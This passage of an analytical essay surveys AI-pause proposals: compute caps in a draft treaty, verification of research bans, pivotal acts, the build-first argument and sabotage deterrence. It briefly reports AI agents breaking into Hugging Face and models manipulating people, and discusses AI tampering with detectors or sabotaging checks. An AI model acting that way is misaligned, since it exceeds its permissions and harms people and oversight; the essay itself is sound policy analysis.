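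Axios compared the situation among American companies to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. If that is right, promises will fail and only enforcement will work. But the companies' own statements suggest a less hopeless situation. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Someone who believes this would rather slow down as long as the others do. Game theorists call that situation a stag hunt, in which each player mainly needs assurance that the others are co-operating. Embedded evaluators could provide some of that assurance, but they would do little about a company whose leaders privately think the danger is small.

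Amodei expects some agreements between governments to be much easier than others. Huamani and Chan list them from easiest to hardest: a ban on obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, tests before release, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and a general slowdown or pause. Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each country with its deterrent. In the autumn of 2026, the United States and China set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is much easier to agree on than even the first item on that list.

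Any pause would also have to be verifiable, and Carlsmith thinks verification is much easier for computing power than for algorithmic research. A few people can improve algorithms without an inspector noticing, and as algorithms improve, any computing power outside the agreement becomes more dangerous. Frontier AI still needs very large numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain, so governments that want to restrain it can start by controlling those chips.

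## Caps on computing power for AI training

A compute cap limits the computing power that developers may use to train AI. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a complete treaty around such a cap in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They wanted to show what the prohibition in the October 2025 statement could look like in practice. Under the treaty's fifteen articles, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers knew how to build it safely.

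Supporters of the caps would have preferred to limit what an AI system can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. An inspector can, however, work out in advance how many operations a training run will need. There is a precedent in arms control, where the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. A numerical limit leaves less to argue about than a ban on "dangerous" tests would.

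### The limits in FLOP

The draft agreement has different rules for different amounts of training compute:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors on site, and approved methods only |
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

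A rule of thumb shows how strict this is. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (the pieces of words it trains on). For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 operations (FLOP). Meta's Llama 3 70B, released in 2024, was about this size.

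That is more than six times the agreement's limit, so the training run would be illegal. To comply, the developer would have to cut the training text to about 2.4 trillion tokens or build a smaller model. The same run would stay below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act. Developers can legally train and sell models above that threshold too, but the Act presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk" and requires its developer to notify the European Commission, test the model, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

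The largest training runs of 2025 probably used more than a hundred times the agreement's limit. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded it by the middle of that year. Anyone can download many of these models and no government could recall every copy, so people could keep using them, but nobody could train them much further.

### Finding and monitoring the chips

Nvidia designs most of the specialised chips that developers use to train frontier models. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine that factories need to produce them. Under the agreement, inspectors would follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre.

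Chips already in use would be harder to track. Within 120 days, each government would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it under monitoring. The owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because such a cluster would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP but two years to reach 10^24. Secretly training the 70-billion-parameter model on it would take more than twelve years. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find data centres with 10,000 chips or more, but that clusters of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find.

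Inspectors would then check that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones. One way is to connect the chips with slow cables, because training moves much more data between chips than running a finished model does.

The rules on running existing models are much looser, and this part of the draft is weaker now than when it was written. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think that existing models could help much in creating superintelligence. Eleven months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and a ban on further training would not have stopped models that already existed. If the agreement took effect now, systems much more capable than those of August 2025 would remain in legal use. Scher and colleagues anticipated this problem, warning that once a trained model can cause a catastrophe, governments have to control its use as well as its training,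 which requires more invasive inspection.

### Six stages

The draft also includes a possible route to the agreement, in six stages:

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. They open secure lines of communication, exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems every year, and warn each other of large training runs.
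3. They negotiate the limits and test ways of verifying them.
4. The agreement takes effect.
5. Governments use the time to work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. They build superintelligence safely.

Scher and colleagues call this a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. The hotline the two countries set up in the autumn of 2026 resembles the first measure in stage two, but the countries have not agreed to warn each other of training runs.

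### Is a cap pre-emptive?

The cap proposed by Scher and colleagues mostly looks like precaution by the four sorting questions, although they conclude that superintelligence "demands preemptive action". It would halt an existing process, the growth of training runs, from outside. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge its drawbacks, including lost benefits, losses to industry and some risk of authoritarian abuse, and defend it as proportionate to the danger. The halt would end when certain conditions were met, such as several years of successful safety research.

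It is less clear that anyone has identified the threat. The agreement defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, without specifying its design. Nobody knows how much training would produce such a system, so Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expected danger. Any unauthorised training above the limit would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. This shifts the burden of proof, as strict precautionary rules do for chemicals. But Scher and colleagues come closer to pre-emption when they contrast their agreement with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of weapons that already exist, and say that theirs would "prevent a threat from existing at all".

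### Why a fixed cap weakens

A limit in FLOP restricts the number of operations, but developers keep improving designs, training methods and data, so a new model can match an older one with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues take their estimate of the rate of this progress from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho and colleagues (2024), which found that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall about threefold a year. That study covered models up to 2023 and had a wide margin of error, from about 1.8-fold to about 5.3-fold a year.

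The rate may have risen since then. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes someone at METR as saying that efficiency gains, more than additional computing power, appear to be a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. The comment includes no figure, so threefold is reasonable to use in calculations but is not a firm measurement of progress in 2026.

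If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years a training run at a cap of *C* achieves what would take *C* × *g*^*t* operations today. The table applies this formula to the agreement, assuming *g* = 3. The last two columns show how far the limits would have to fall to keep the most capable legal model and the most capable model someone could train in secret at today's level.

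| Years | What 10^24 FLOP can achieve, in today's FLOP | Cap needed to hold ability constant | Largest unmonitored cluster, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 9.0 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 0.2 |

At this rate, a legal training run in a little more than four years could produce a model that would take 10^26 FLOP to train today. The draft is already a year old, so 10^24 FLOP now achieves about as much as 3 × 10^24 did when the limit was chosen. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that the draft described as near the state of the art in August 2025, took 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Most of the limit's safety margin has probably gone, and no one has signed the draft yet.

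Progress also comes in sudden jumps that averages don't show. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, about as much as two years of ordinary progress. A government relying on the average would have had little warning of that jump.

One response is to keep lowering the cap. The agreement would let the head of its technical body lower it immediately for thirty days, after which the United States and China would both have to approve the change. But by the third year in the table, the limit on unmonitored clusters would be less than one H100, and inspectors would soon have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could monitor them and think it would be wrong in any case.

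The other response is to stop the algorithms from improving. The draft would restrict research on more efficient or more capable general-purpose AI, on training methods that work across many scattered computers, and on the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery, would remain legal.

### From training runs to research papers

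Restricting research means intervening much earlier than limiting training runs does. A very large training run might itself produce a dangerous system. A paper on a more efficient training method harms nobody, but it might let someone build a dangerous system years later with fewer chips. Like pre-emption, banning such papers acts on the conditions from which a threat could form, but it stops an activity instead of starting a new one. The ban could also extend to approaches that do not work well yet, such as AI modelled on the brain, if they began to look capable of producing superintelligence.

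Scher and colleagues point out that a ban on machine learning alone might encourage researchers to invent methods that fall outside the definition, so they broaden it. This resembles the cycle Massumi describes, because a restriction that pushes research into new forms becomes a reason for further restrictions. Here, however, the cycle is only a possibility, since many researchers might change jobs instead.

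Research is also harder to detect than large data centres. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026) examines how governments could check that other countries were obeying a ban. Scher cites a study of the new techniques behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of the techniques with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. The agreement would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters.

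The other half needed more computing power. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so anyone who wants to advance the frontier eventually has to test them at a scale that inspectors are more likely to notice. Also, fairly few people have the necessary skills, probably tens of thousands.

Scher lists 28 mechanisms that might help, several of which have precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and similar auditors could work full time inside AI companies. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and a similar scheme could reward people who report secret projects. Other ideas include sting operations, software that monitors employees' computers, and lie detectors, although their reliability for screening has not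 been established. AI could also check companies' code for banned research, provided that nobody could trick it and it did not sabotage the check. Scher presents the list as a basis for further research, and warns that some of the mechanisms are not ready and others may prove undesirable.

A research ban matters a great deal to a halt that might last decades, and it could work without catching everyone. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and the loss of funding would reduce the effort going into frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, then at 10 per cent efficiency would improve by about 12 per cent a year (3^0.1 ≈ 1.12), and it would take about 42 years, instead of four, for a cap of 10^24 FLOP to allow what 10^26 allows now.

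But progress may not slow in proportion to the drop in research effort, because the people who continued might be the most committed or the most talented. Scher also expects AI systems to do much of the research by the time an agreement takes effect. These systems would be easy to copy, and a small one might run on a home computer. On the other hand, monitoring them closely would raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring human scientists.

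### Limiting the share of computing spent on research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, proposed a milder limit. AI companies would record what all their chips were doing, classify each task by whether it helped to make AI more capable, and publish the totals after an independent audit. They would then limit the share of computing power that goes to capability research. The plan's example is a company that uses 64 per cent of its computing power for capability research, 19 per cent for serving customers and 4 per cent for other research, including safety. A cap of 15 per cent would free more than three-quarters of the computing power used for capability research, making it available for customers and safety.

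Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think this would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to adopt something more durable. One of the two options they name is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's international agreement.

This limit deals with efficiency better than a FLOP cap does, because experiments on new algorithms also use computing power and would count towards the 15 per cent, as would training new models. But the amount of computing power it allows grows with the company's total. If that total tripled in a year, 15 per cent of it would equal 45 per cent of the old total. The classification of experiments is also open to dispute, because many improve both safety and capability. Larsen and Dean would count all of these as capability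 research, which is strict but gives companies a reason to avoid some useful safety work.

Anthropic has promised a narrower limit. It will not use a new frontier model to help improve future models for the first 14 days after training it, according to an extract from Amodei's second essay quoted in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026). This gives people some time to study the model before it contributes to its successor, but it does not restrict most of the company's research.

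### Altman, Brockman and limits on intelligence

Some people want to limit how capable AI becomes instead of how much computing power its developers use. Newton (2026) reported in October, in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, that the idea was gaining support at The Curve, an annual conference of AI executives, officials and non-profits in Berkeley. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", while calling it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

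The first of the essay's two principles is that these limits should exist even for AI that shares human values, since something far beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. The second principle is that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not propose a number for that threshold, say who would check compliance or suggest a penalty for breaking the rules.

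*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on the essay, concluded that the essay's "evolving" limit amounted to having no limits. That fairly describes its immediate effect, because such a limit could always stay just ahead of the latest model. Still, the essay commits the heads of a leading company to the view that some AI would be too capable to build even if it were well behaved, and other people can now ask them where the limit is.

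In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between eight equally likely ones, so lower is better. If a new algorithm makes pretraining more efficient, a model trained with the same compute reaches a lower perplexity. A limit on perplexity would therefore reflect the improvement, whereas a limit in FLOP would not.

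A cap on perplexity would also miss some progress, because developers measure perplexity before the later training that teaches a model to reason and carry out tasks. They can improve that later training without changing the score. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress such a cap would miss, using models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on an index of capabilities rose 52 per cent as fast as the scores of the best downloadable models overall, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If this holds for the leading companies, a perplexity cap would slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov is unsure that it does, and companies that could no longer improve perplexity would presumably put much more effort into other ways of improving their models.

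### Surveillance, concentrated power and lost benefits

The research restrictions raise the most serious objection about surveillance. Under the draft agreement, American and Chinese officials could interview scientists who had worked on banned topics and track where they were employed. Scher and colleagues reply that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict the publication of nuclear research, and that few scientists would be affected. They could add that surveillance might be worse without the restrictions, because governments would eventually have to monitor everybody's computers if algorithms kept improving. But nuclear secrets are a weak precedent, because few people ever knew how to build a bomb, while millions have taken courses in machine learning. American courts have also never settled whether the law that makes some nuclear ideas secret as soon as anyone thinks of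 them is constitutional.

The agreement would also give the United States and China a great deal of power. They would initially be the only members of its executive council, each with a veto, and the council could amend the agreement without a vote by the other member countries. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. Those that refused could eventually face force, including attacks on their data centres.

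Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is more dangerous, because a private company may build superintelligence and leave control of it with perhaps one to ten people. This is a good reason to prefer the agreement to an unregulated race, but a weaker reason to prefer it to licensing or other regulation, which might also keep superintelligence out of private hands. They reject such regulation mainly because they think regulators don't know how to make superintelligence safe either, so the case for accepting so much concentrated power depends on how hard that technical problem is.

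The last objection is Amodei's argument that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. The agreement addresses the second possibility by binding China, provided that inspectors could detect cheating. It would also preserve some of the benefits, because people could go on using existing models and developers could get permission for larger training runs in areas such as medicine.

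A long halt could still cause many deaths. Under the assumptions used for a one-year delay, a twenty-year halt would have to lower the probability of extinction by about 7.5 percentage points to prevent more deaths than it caused. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, so the halt would have to remove three-quarters of that risk. Someone who puts the risk at 2 per cent would reject the halt, because even eliminating that risk would prevent too few deaths.

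Scher and colleagues wrote that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. They estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

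## Pivotal acts and the case for building powerful AI first

People who expect AI development to end in extinction may look for a way to stop it without governments if governments will not agree to halt it. One proposed way is a pivotal act, a single action, usually taken with the help of powerful AI, that is meant to end the danger of others building catastrophic AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defined the term and made the best-known argument that humanity needs such an act. Several AI companies have relied on a related but milder argument that powerful AI is coming anyway, so careful developers should build it before careless ones do.

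### What counts as a pivotal act

Yudkowsky wrote the entry *Pivotal act* for Arbital, an online reference work, in 2015. His own definition covers any action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later", and it does not mention rival developers or force. According to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, the term spread quickly only after 2021, and most people learned it from context without reading the entry.

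The billion-year criterion is meant to exclude small influences. Yudkowsky imagined a funder who offers grants for AI safety and receives a paper on self-driving trucks. The applicant argues that unemployed drivers would slow the economy, which would make countries more hostile and therefore more likely to race each other to build AI. All of this may be true, but unemployment among truck drivers is only one small influence among a great many.

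He compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, with red aces good and black aces fatal. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10 to 90 per cent would be pivotal, while one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent would be highly desirable but would leave the game much as before.

A pivotal act on this definition does not have to hurt anyone. One of Yudkowsky's examples is an AI that copies fifty human researchers into computers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed, so that they would do about 27 years of work in a day. They might still fail to make AI safe, but they would work much faster than their competitors.

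The example that made the term notorious, "burn all GPUs", is much harsher. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky used it to mean having an AI build tiny machines that would find and destroy every graphics processor, the kind of chip developers use to train AI. He wrote that he did not advocate this, because the machines would have to work all over the open world and so would be needlessly hard to control. He meant the example only to show roughly how powerful an act would have to be. He thought every act that would work was politically unacceptable, so he chose one he could disown. Readers therefore know how drastic the act would be but not what it is, which makes the idea hard to assess.

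### Why Yudkowsky thought someone had to act

The post is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Its case for a pivotal act has five steps:

1. An AGI much more capable than people will kill everyone unless its builders have aligned it, which here means only that it leaves people alive. They have to succeed the first time, because nobody would survive to correct a mistake.
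2. Other developers will soon catch up, since graphics processors are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Yudkowsky expected five more developers to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first.
3. Persuasion will not stop them all. If every large company held back, smaller ones would get there later, unless progress in both chips and software stopped completely across the world.
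4. A weak, safe AI does not help. A sponge is also very safe, Yudkowsky points out, but building one does not prevent another company from destroying the world six months later.
5. The first developers of AGI therefore have to use it for something large enough to stop everyone else.

The second step has remained a fairly accurate description of the industry. For example, Scher and colleagues estimated that the American lead over China was short, which is consistent with it. The first step is much more contested.

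Yudkowsky also argued that an AI that could stop every other project would be powerful enough to kill everyone, so its builders would have to solve the alignment problem before they used it. He compared such a system to a nuclear core that melts down unless people keep it stable. "There are no pivotal weak acts," he wrote, and much of the rest of the post explains why he expected developers to fail at building an AI strong enough for a pivotal act.

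### Critch's objections

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch agreed that AGI could cause human extinction and that, if the world let every project continue, one of the others would probably build an unsafe system. But he rejected the conclusion that the first developer has to stop them by force. He argued that a company will probably develop other surprising abilities on the way to AGI. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and they can help bring in regulation. Critch thought advocates of pivotal acts had assumed that technologists must do everything themselves.

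The events of 2026 partly support Critch. OpenAI's agents gave an unplanned demonstration of some alarming abilities when they broke into Hugging Face. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that 1,134 AI workers had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter within a week of the company's disclosure. In September, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic addressed the UN Security Council, but the White House accord that followed was voluntary. Evidence seems to alarm outsiders faster than it gets them to regulate, and Yudkowsky's argument depends on there being very little time.

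Critch also objects that planning a pivotal act does harm even if nobody carries it out. A laboratory that means to shut down its rivals has to hire people willing to hack into other companies' computers or destroy their hardware. Other institutions will not want to work with it, and its managers will have reason to worry that an employee with a different idea of the greater good might use the AI against them. Rivals will hear of the plan when staff change jobs, and will fear for their property and even their physical safety. They will hurry to finish first and take more risks. Critch had met at least a dozen people who seriously favoured such plans, though he knew of no successful AI company that did.

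Critch wanted humanity to be able to disable hardware in an emergency, for example if an AGI escaped onto the internet, but he did not want AI companies to be the ones planning to build the tools for this.

### A pivotal process and the replies to it

Critch's second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), proposed reaching the same result through many actors. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices uses electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part. Critch expected a process to be safer because it would not change the whole world at once, and easier because it would not frighten everyone else, though he did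 not claim that humanity would manage it.

Yudkowsky answered that the proposal sounded gentle only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such measures are.

Other commenters asked how the devices would recognise a rogue AI. A more sensitive detector would miss fewer rogue systems but shut down more harmless computers. Engineers could keep improving the detector, but each update would give an AI another chance to tamper with it. If the system checked 10 million servers a day and wrongly flagged one in a million, it would attack ten harmless machines every day, perhaps including some in countries that had never agreed to the scheme.

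The most useful reply in the discussion of Critch's post separates two meanings of "safer", since a policy can be less likely to cause a disaster or less likely to be followed by one. When American regulators held back COVID-19 tests early in 2020, they reduced the potential harm from faulty tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, a laboratory that gives up on pivotal acts becomes less dangerous itself, but the world may still be in more danger if a careless rival finishes first. The commenter welcomed pivotal processes but did not want pivotal acts stigmatised, in case one turned out to be necessary.

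A more sceptical commenter traced the dispute to different expectations about how AI will change the world. People who expect one sudden change look for a single decisive response, while people who expect gradual change look for many small ones. The commenter guessed that a planned pivotal act had only a 2 to 5 per cent chance of being the solution.

In a debate over the meaning of the term, another sceptic challenged readers to name a pivotal act from the past three billion years. The nearest case may be one that Bertrand Russell suggested between 1945 and 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs, which was to use the threat of war to make the Soviet Union accept international control. The American government did not do so, the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and humanity has so far survived having several nuclear powers. This counts against the idea that a leader must always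 disarm its rivals while it can. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that an unaligned AGI, unlike a bomb, would act without anyone deciding to use it.

### Yudkowsky's position since 2025

Yudkowsky now puts his hopes in governments. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, the institute's president, calls for an international halt to developing superintelligence. Governments would enforce the halt by bombing illegal data centres if necessary. Their institute has drafted an agreement that sets out the details.

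The treaty proposal is less of a reversal than it looks, because the third step of the 2022 argument already made an exception for a complete worldwide stop to progress in chips and software. Yudkowsky did not then expect such a stop, which the treaty is meant to bring about. The treaty also resembles Critch's pivotal process, since many states would carry it out openly and in stages. But the draft agreement specifies who would inspect the computers and what would happen to countries that refused, details that Yudkowsky had complained Critch left out.

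### Which logic a pivotal act follows

A pivotal act looks like precaution in its timing, because it would come after someone had identified the danger and before the harm. Yudkowsky also names the cause of the danger, describes how people would die and thinks the disaster nearly certain to happen, whereas nobody can identify the causes of Massumi's indeterminate threat in advance. But Yudkowsky cannot name the culprit, who might work for a large company or for a small open-source project. The act therefore has to deal with everybody's chips, although most of their owners would never build an AGI.

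The method is much closer to pre-emption. To burn all GPUs, a group would have to build the most powerful AI in the world and then let it act everywhere at once. That group would then have disarmed all the others. *We should think about the pivotal act again* raises the question of what would stop people from making new chips. If nothing did, the group would have to keep watch and be ready to act again, so a single act would turn into permanent rule.

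The treatment of harm is harder to classify. Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept an AGI that could carry out a pivotal task with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people.

Pre-emption as Anderson describes it is indifferent to its side effects, whereas Yudkowsky weighs the side effects of a pivotal act against the risk of extinction. Suppose the chance of extinction is *p* if nobody acts and *q* if somebody does. Leaving aside smaller harms, the act is worth attempting only if *q* is lower than *p*. An act with a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone would therefore reduce the danger for someone who puts *p* at 99 per cent, but multiply it by five for someone who puts *p* at 10 per cent.

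The third sorting question, about method, matters most for judging a pivotal act, because the harms that Critch describes come from the method. Rivals would fear a laboratory that planned to destroy their hardware, even if it had described the threat precisely. Describing the threat still matters, because it lets critics dispute Yudkowsky's steps one at a time. A pivotal act is therefore best classed as pre-emption against a determinate threat, a combination that Anderson's table does not allow for. Massumi's cycle could still start, but from the rivals' fear rather than from ignorance of the danger.

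### The argument for building first

No leading company has announced a pivotal act, but some began with Yudkowsky's premise that somebody else would build powerful AI if they did not. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They helped found OpenAI that December. OpenAI's 2018 charter said that the company had to be at the leading edge of AI capabilities because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its model Claude calls the company's strategy "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier.

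Yudkowsky's fourth step is a problem for this argument. If a careful company builds a safe AGI and does nothing else with it, a careless one can still build an unsafe AGI a year later. Being first helps only if it changes what the others do. A leading company might set an example, persuade governments to regulate, or use its AI to improve everyone's defences. These options are gentler than a pivotal act but less certain to work.

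Joining the race may also make it faster. Suppose a careless developer working alone would have a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careful one a 10 per cent chance. If the careful developer joins and has an even chance of finishing first, the average risk falls to 15 per cent, provided that the first to finish determines whether there is a catastrophe. But if competition makes both hurry, adding more than 5 percentage points to the risk whoever wins, it would have been better for the careful developer to stay out.

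The history of the industry suggests that this effect is real. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk launched xAI in 2023, a few months after signing the letter that called for a pause. Each new company gave the others another competitor. Amodei's admission about Anthropic's effect on the field also suggests that the effect is real.

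It is also unclear how much safer the careful developers are. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. Anthropic's models had manipulated people on the internet, and Benton thought the company had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face break-in partly by luck. If so, the example's gap between 20 and 10 per cent is too large, and there is less to gain from joining the race.

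### The comparison with laboratory viruses

Building dangerous AI to learn how to control it resembles making a dangerous virus in a laboratory to study defences against it. In both cases, researchers create what they fear under conditions they hope to control, before it appears under worse ones. Both fit Anderson's description of pre-emption in their method, because they start a new process instead of halting an existing one. Amodei's comparison of the 2023 models to bacteria is an argument for doing this with AI, since it implies that researchers need capable models to learn about dangerous ones.

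But a laboratory keeps its virus locked up, while an AI company sells its model to as many customers as it can and uses the revenue to build the next one. Rival developers also speed up when one of them gets ahead, whereas studying a virus in a laboratory does not make viruses in the wild evolve faster. Governments have also been stricter about viruses. In October 2014 the United States stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, after setting up a procedure for weighing the risks and benefits of such experiments before funding them. An AI company mostly decides for itself whether what it will learn from a more dangerous model is worth the risk.

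### Bengio's call to leave

Yoshua Bengio, whose research on deep learning helped make today's AI possible, rejects the argument for building first. He told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that AI companies admit their products could be catastrophic but "say they are locked in a race" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). On 8 October, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he urged their safety-minded employees to resign. He observed that each American company believes it must win because only it would use the technology morally. At most one can be right about that, and Bengio thinks none is ready to build such AI safely.

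He also thinks safety teams are failing to slow the race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the companies' main goal of getting the next model ready to ship. He quotes Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in September led to a surge of public concern about AI, according to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Coxon described colleagues who had accepted that the race was happening and tried to make their own work as safe as possible, even though they thought it might all get out of control.

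The obvious reply is that careless employees will replace the careful ones who leave, which is the argument for building first applied to individuals. Bengio concedes that people inside the companies have much more information and many more resources than the public does. But working for a frontier company is no longer the only way to get such access. Benton left Anthropic to join the evaluator METR, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators similar access. How well this substitutes for working at a company depends on whether the companies keep that promise when an evaluator finds something embarrassing.

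Many of the scientists who worked on the atomic bomb joined because they feared that Germany would build one first. Late in 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, and he resigned. Almost all of his colleagues stayed, and the work went on even after Germany surrendered, which shows that a project can continue after the threat that justified it has gone. AI employees who accept the argument for building first could decide now what news about their rivals would make them leave.

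Bengio has an interest in this because he wants some of these people to work at LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. He describes LawZero as running its own race, to avoid a catastrophic loss of control. It has no shareholders, so it has less reason than a company to release a model before it is ready. But Yudkowsky's remark about the sponge applies to LawZero too. Even if LawZero succeeds, its AI will protect people from other developers' systems only if those developers adopt its methods or somebody can use its AI to guard against those systems.

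## Threats to sabotage a rival's AI project

A government that fears a foreign AI project can use spies, hackers and missiles against it, options that private developers lack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed using these options as a deterrent, which it called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). The idea is that no state will bid for AI dominance if it expects rivals to disable its project. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplied AI companies with training data.

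### How the threat should work

Suppose the United States races towards superintelligence. If it loses control of the system, China is in danger along with everyone else. If it keeps control, it may develop weapons that cancel out China's nuclear forces. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that China would not wait to learn which happened, and that the United States would not wait if China were ahead. Leaders who understand this have little reason to start a race they expect a rival to stop.

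Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. In their example, a developer makes 10,000 copies of an AI that does first-rate research at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up overall progress only tenfold, a country with a six-month head start would make progress that would have taken five years at the old pace before its rival began.

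States could respond to such a project in steps, which the proposal arranges as an escalation ladder:

1. Spying on the developers
2. Covert sabotage that slows or spoils the training of a model
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply
4. Physical attacks on the same targets
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are "likely unnecessary". To keep the standoff stable, they suggest that each side know the other's escalation ladder, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war, and that companies build large data centres far from cities. They also suggest that inspectors, perhaps AI systems that report only whether a site complies, could distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services.

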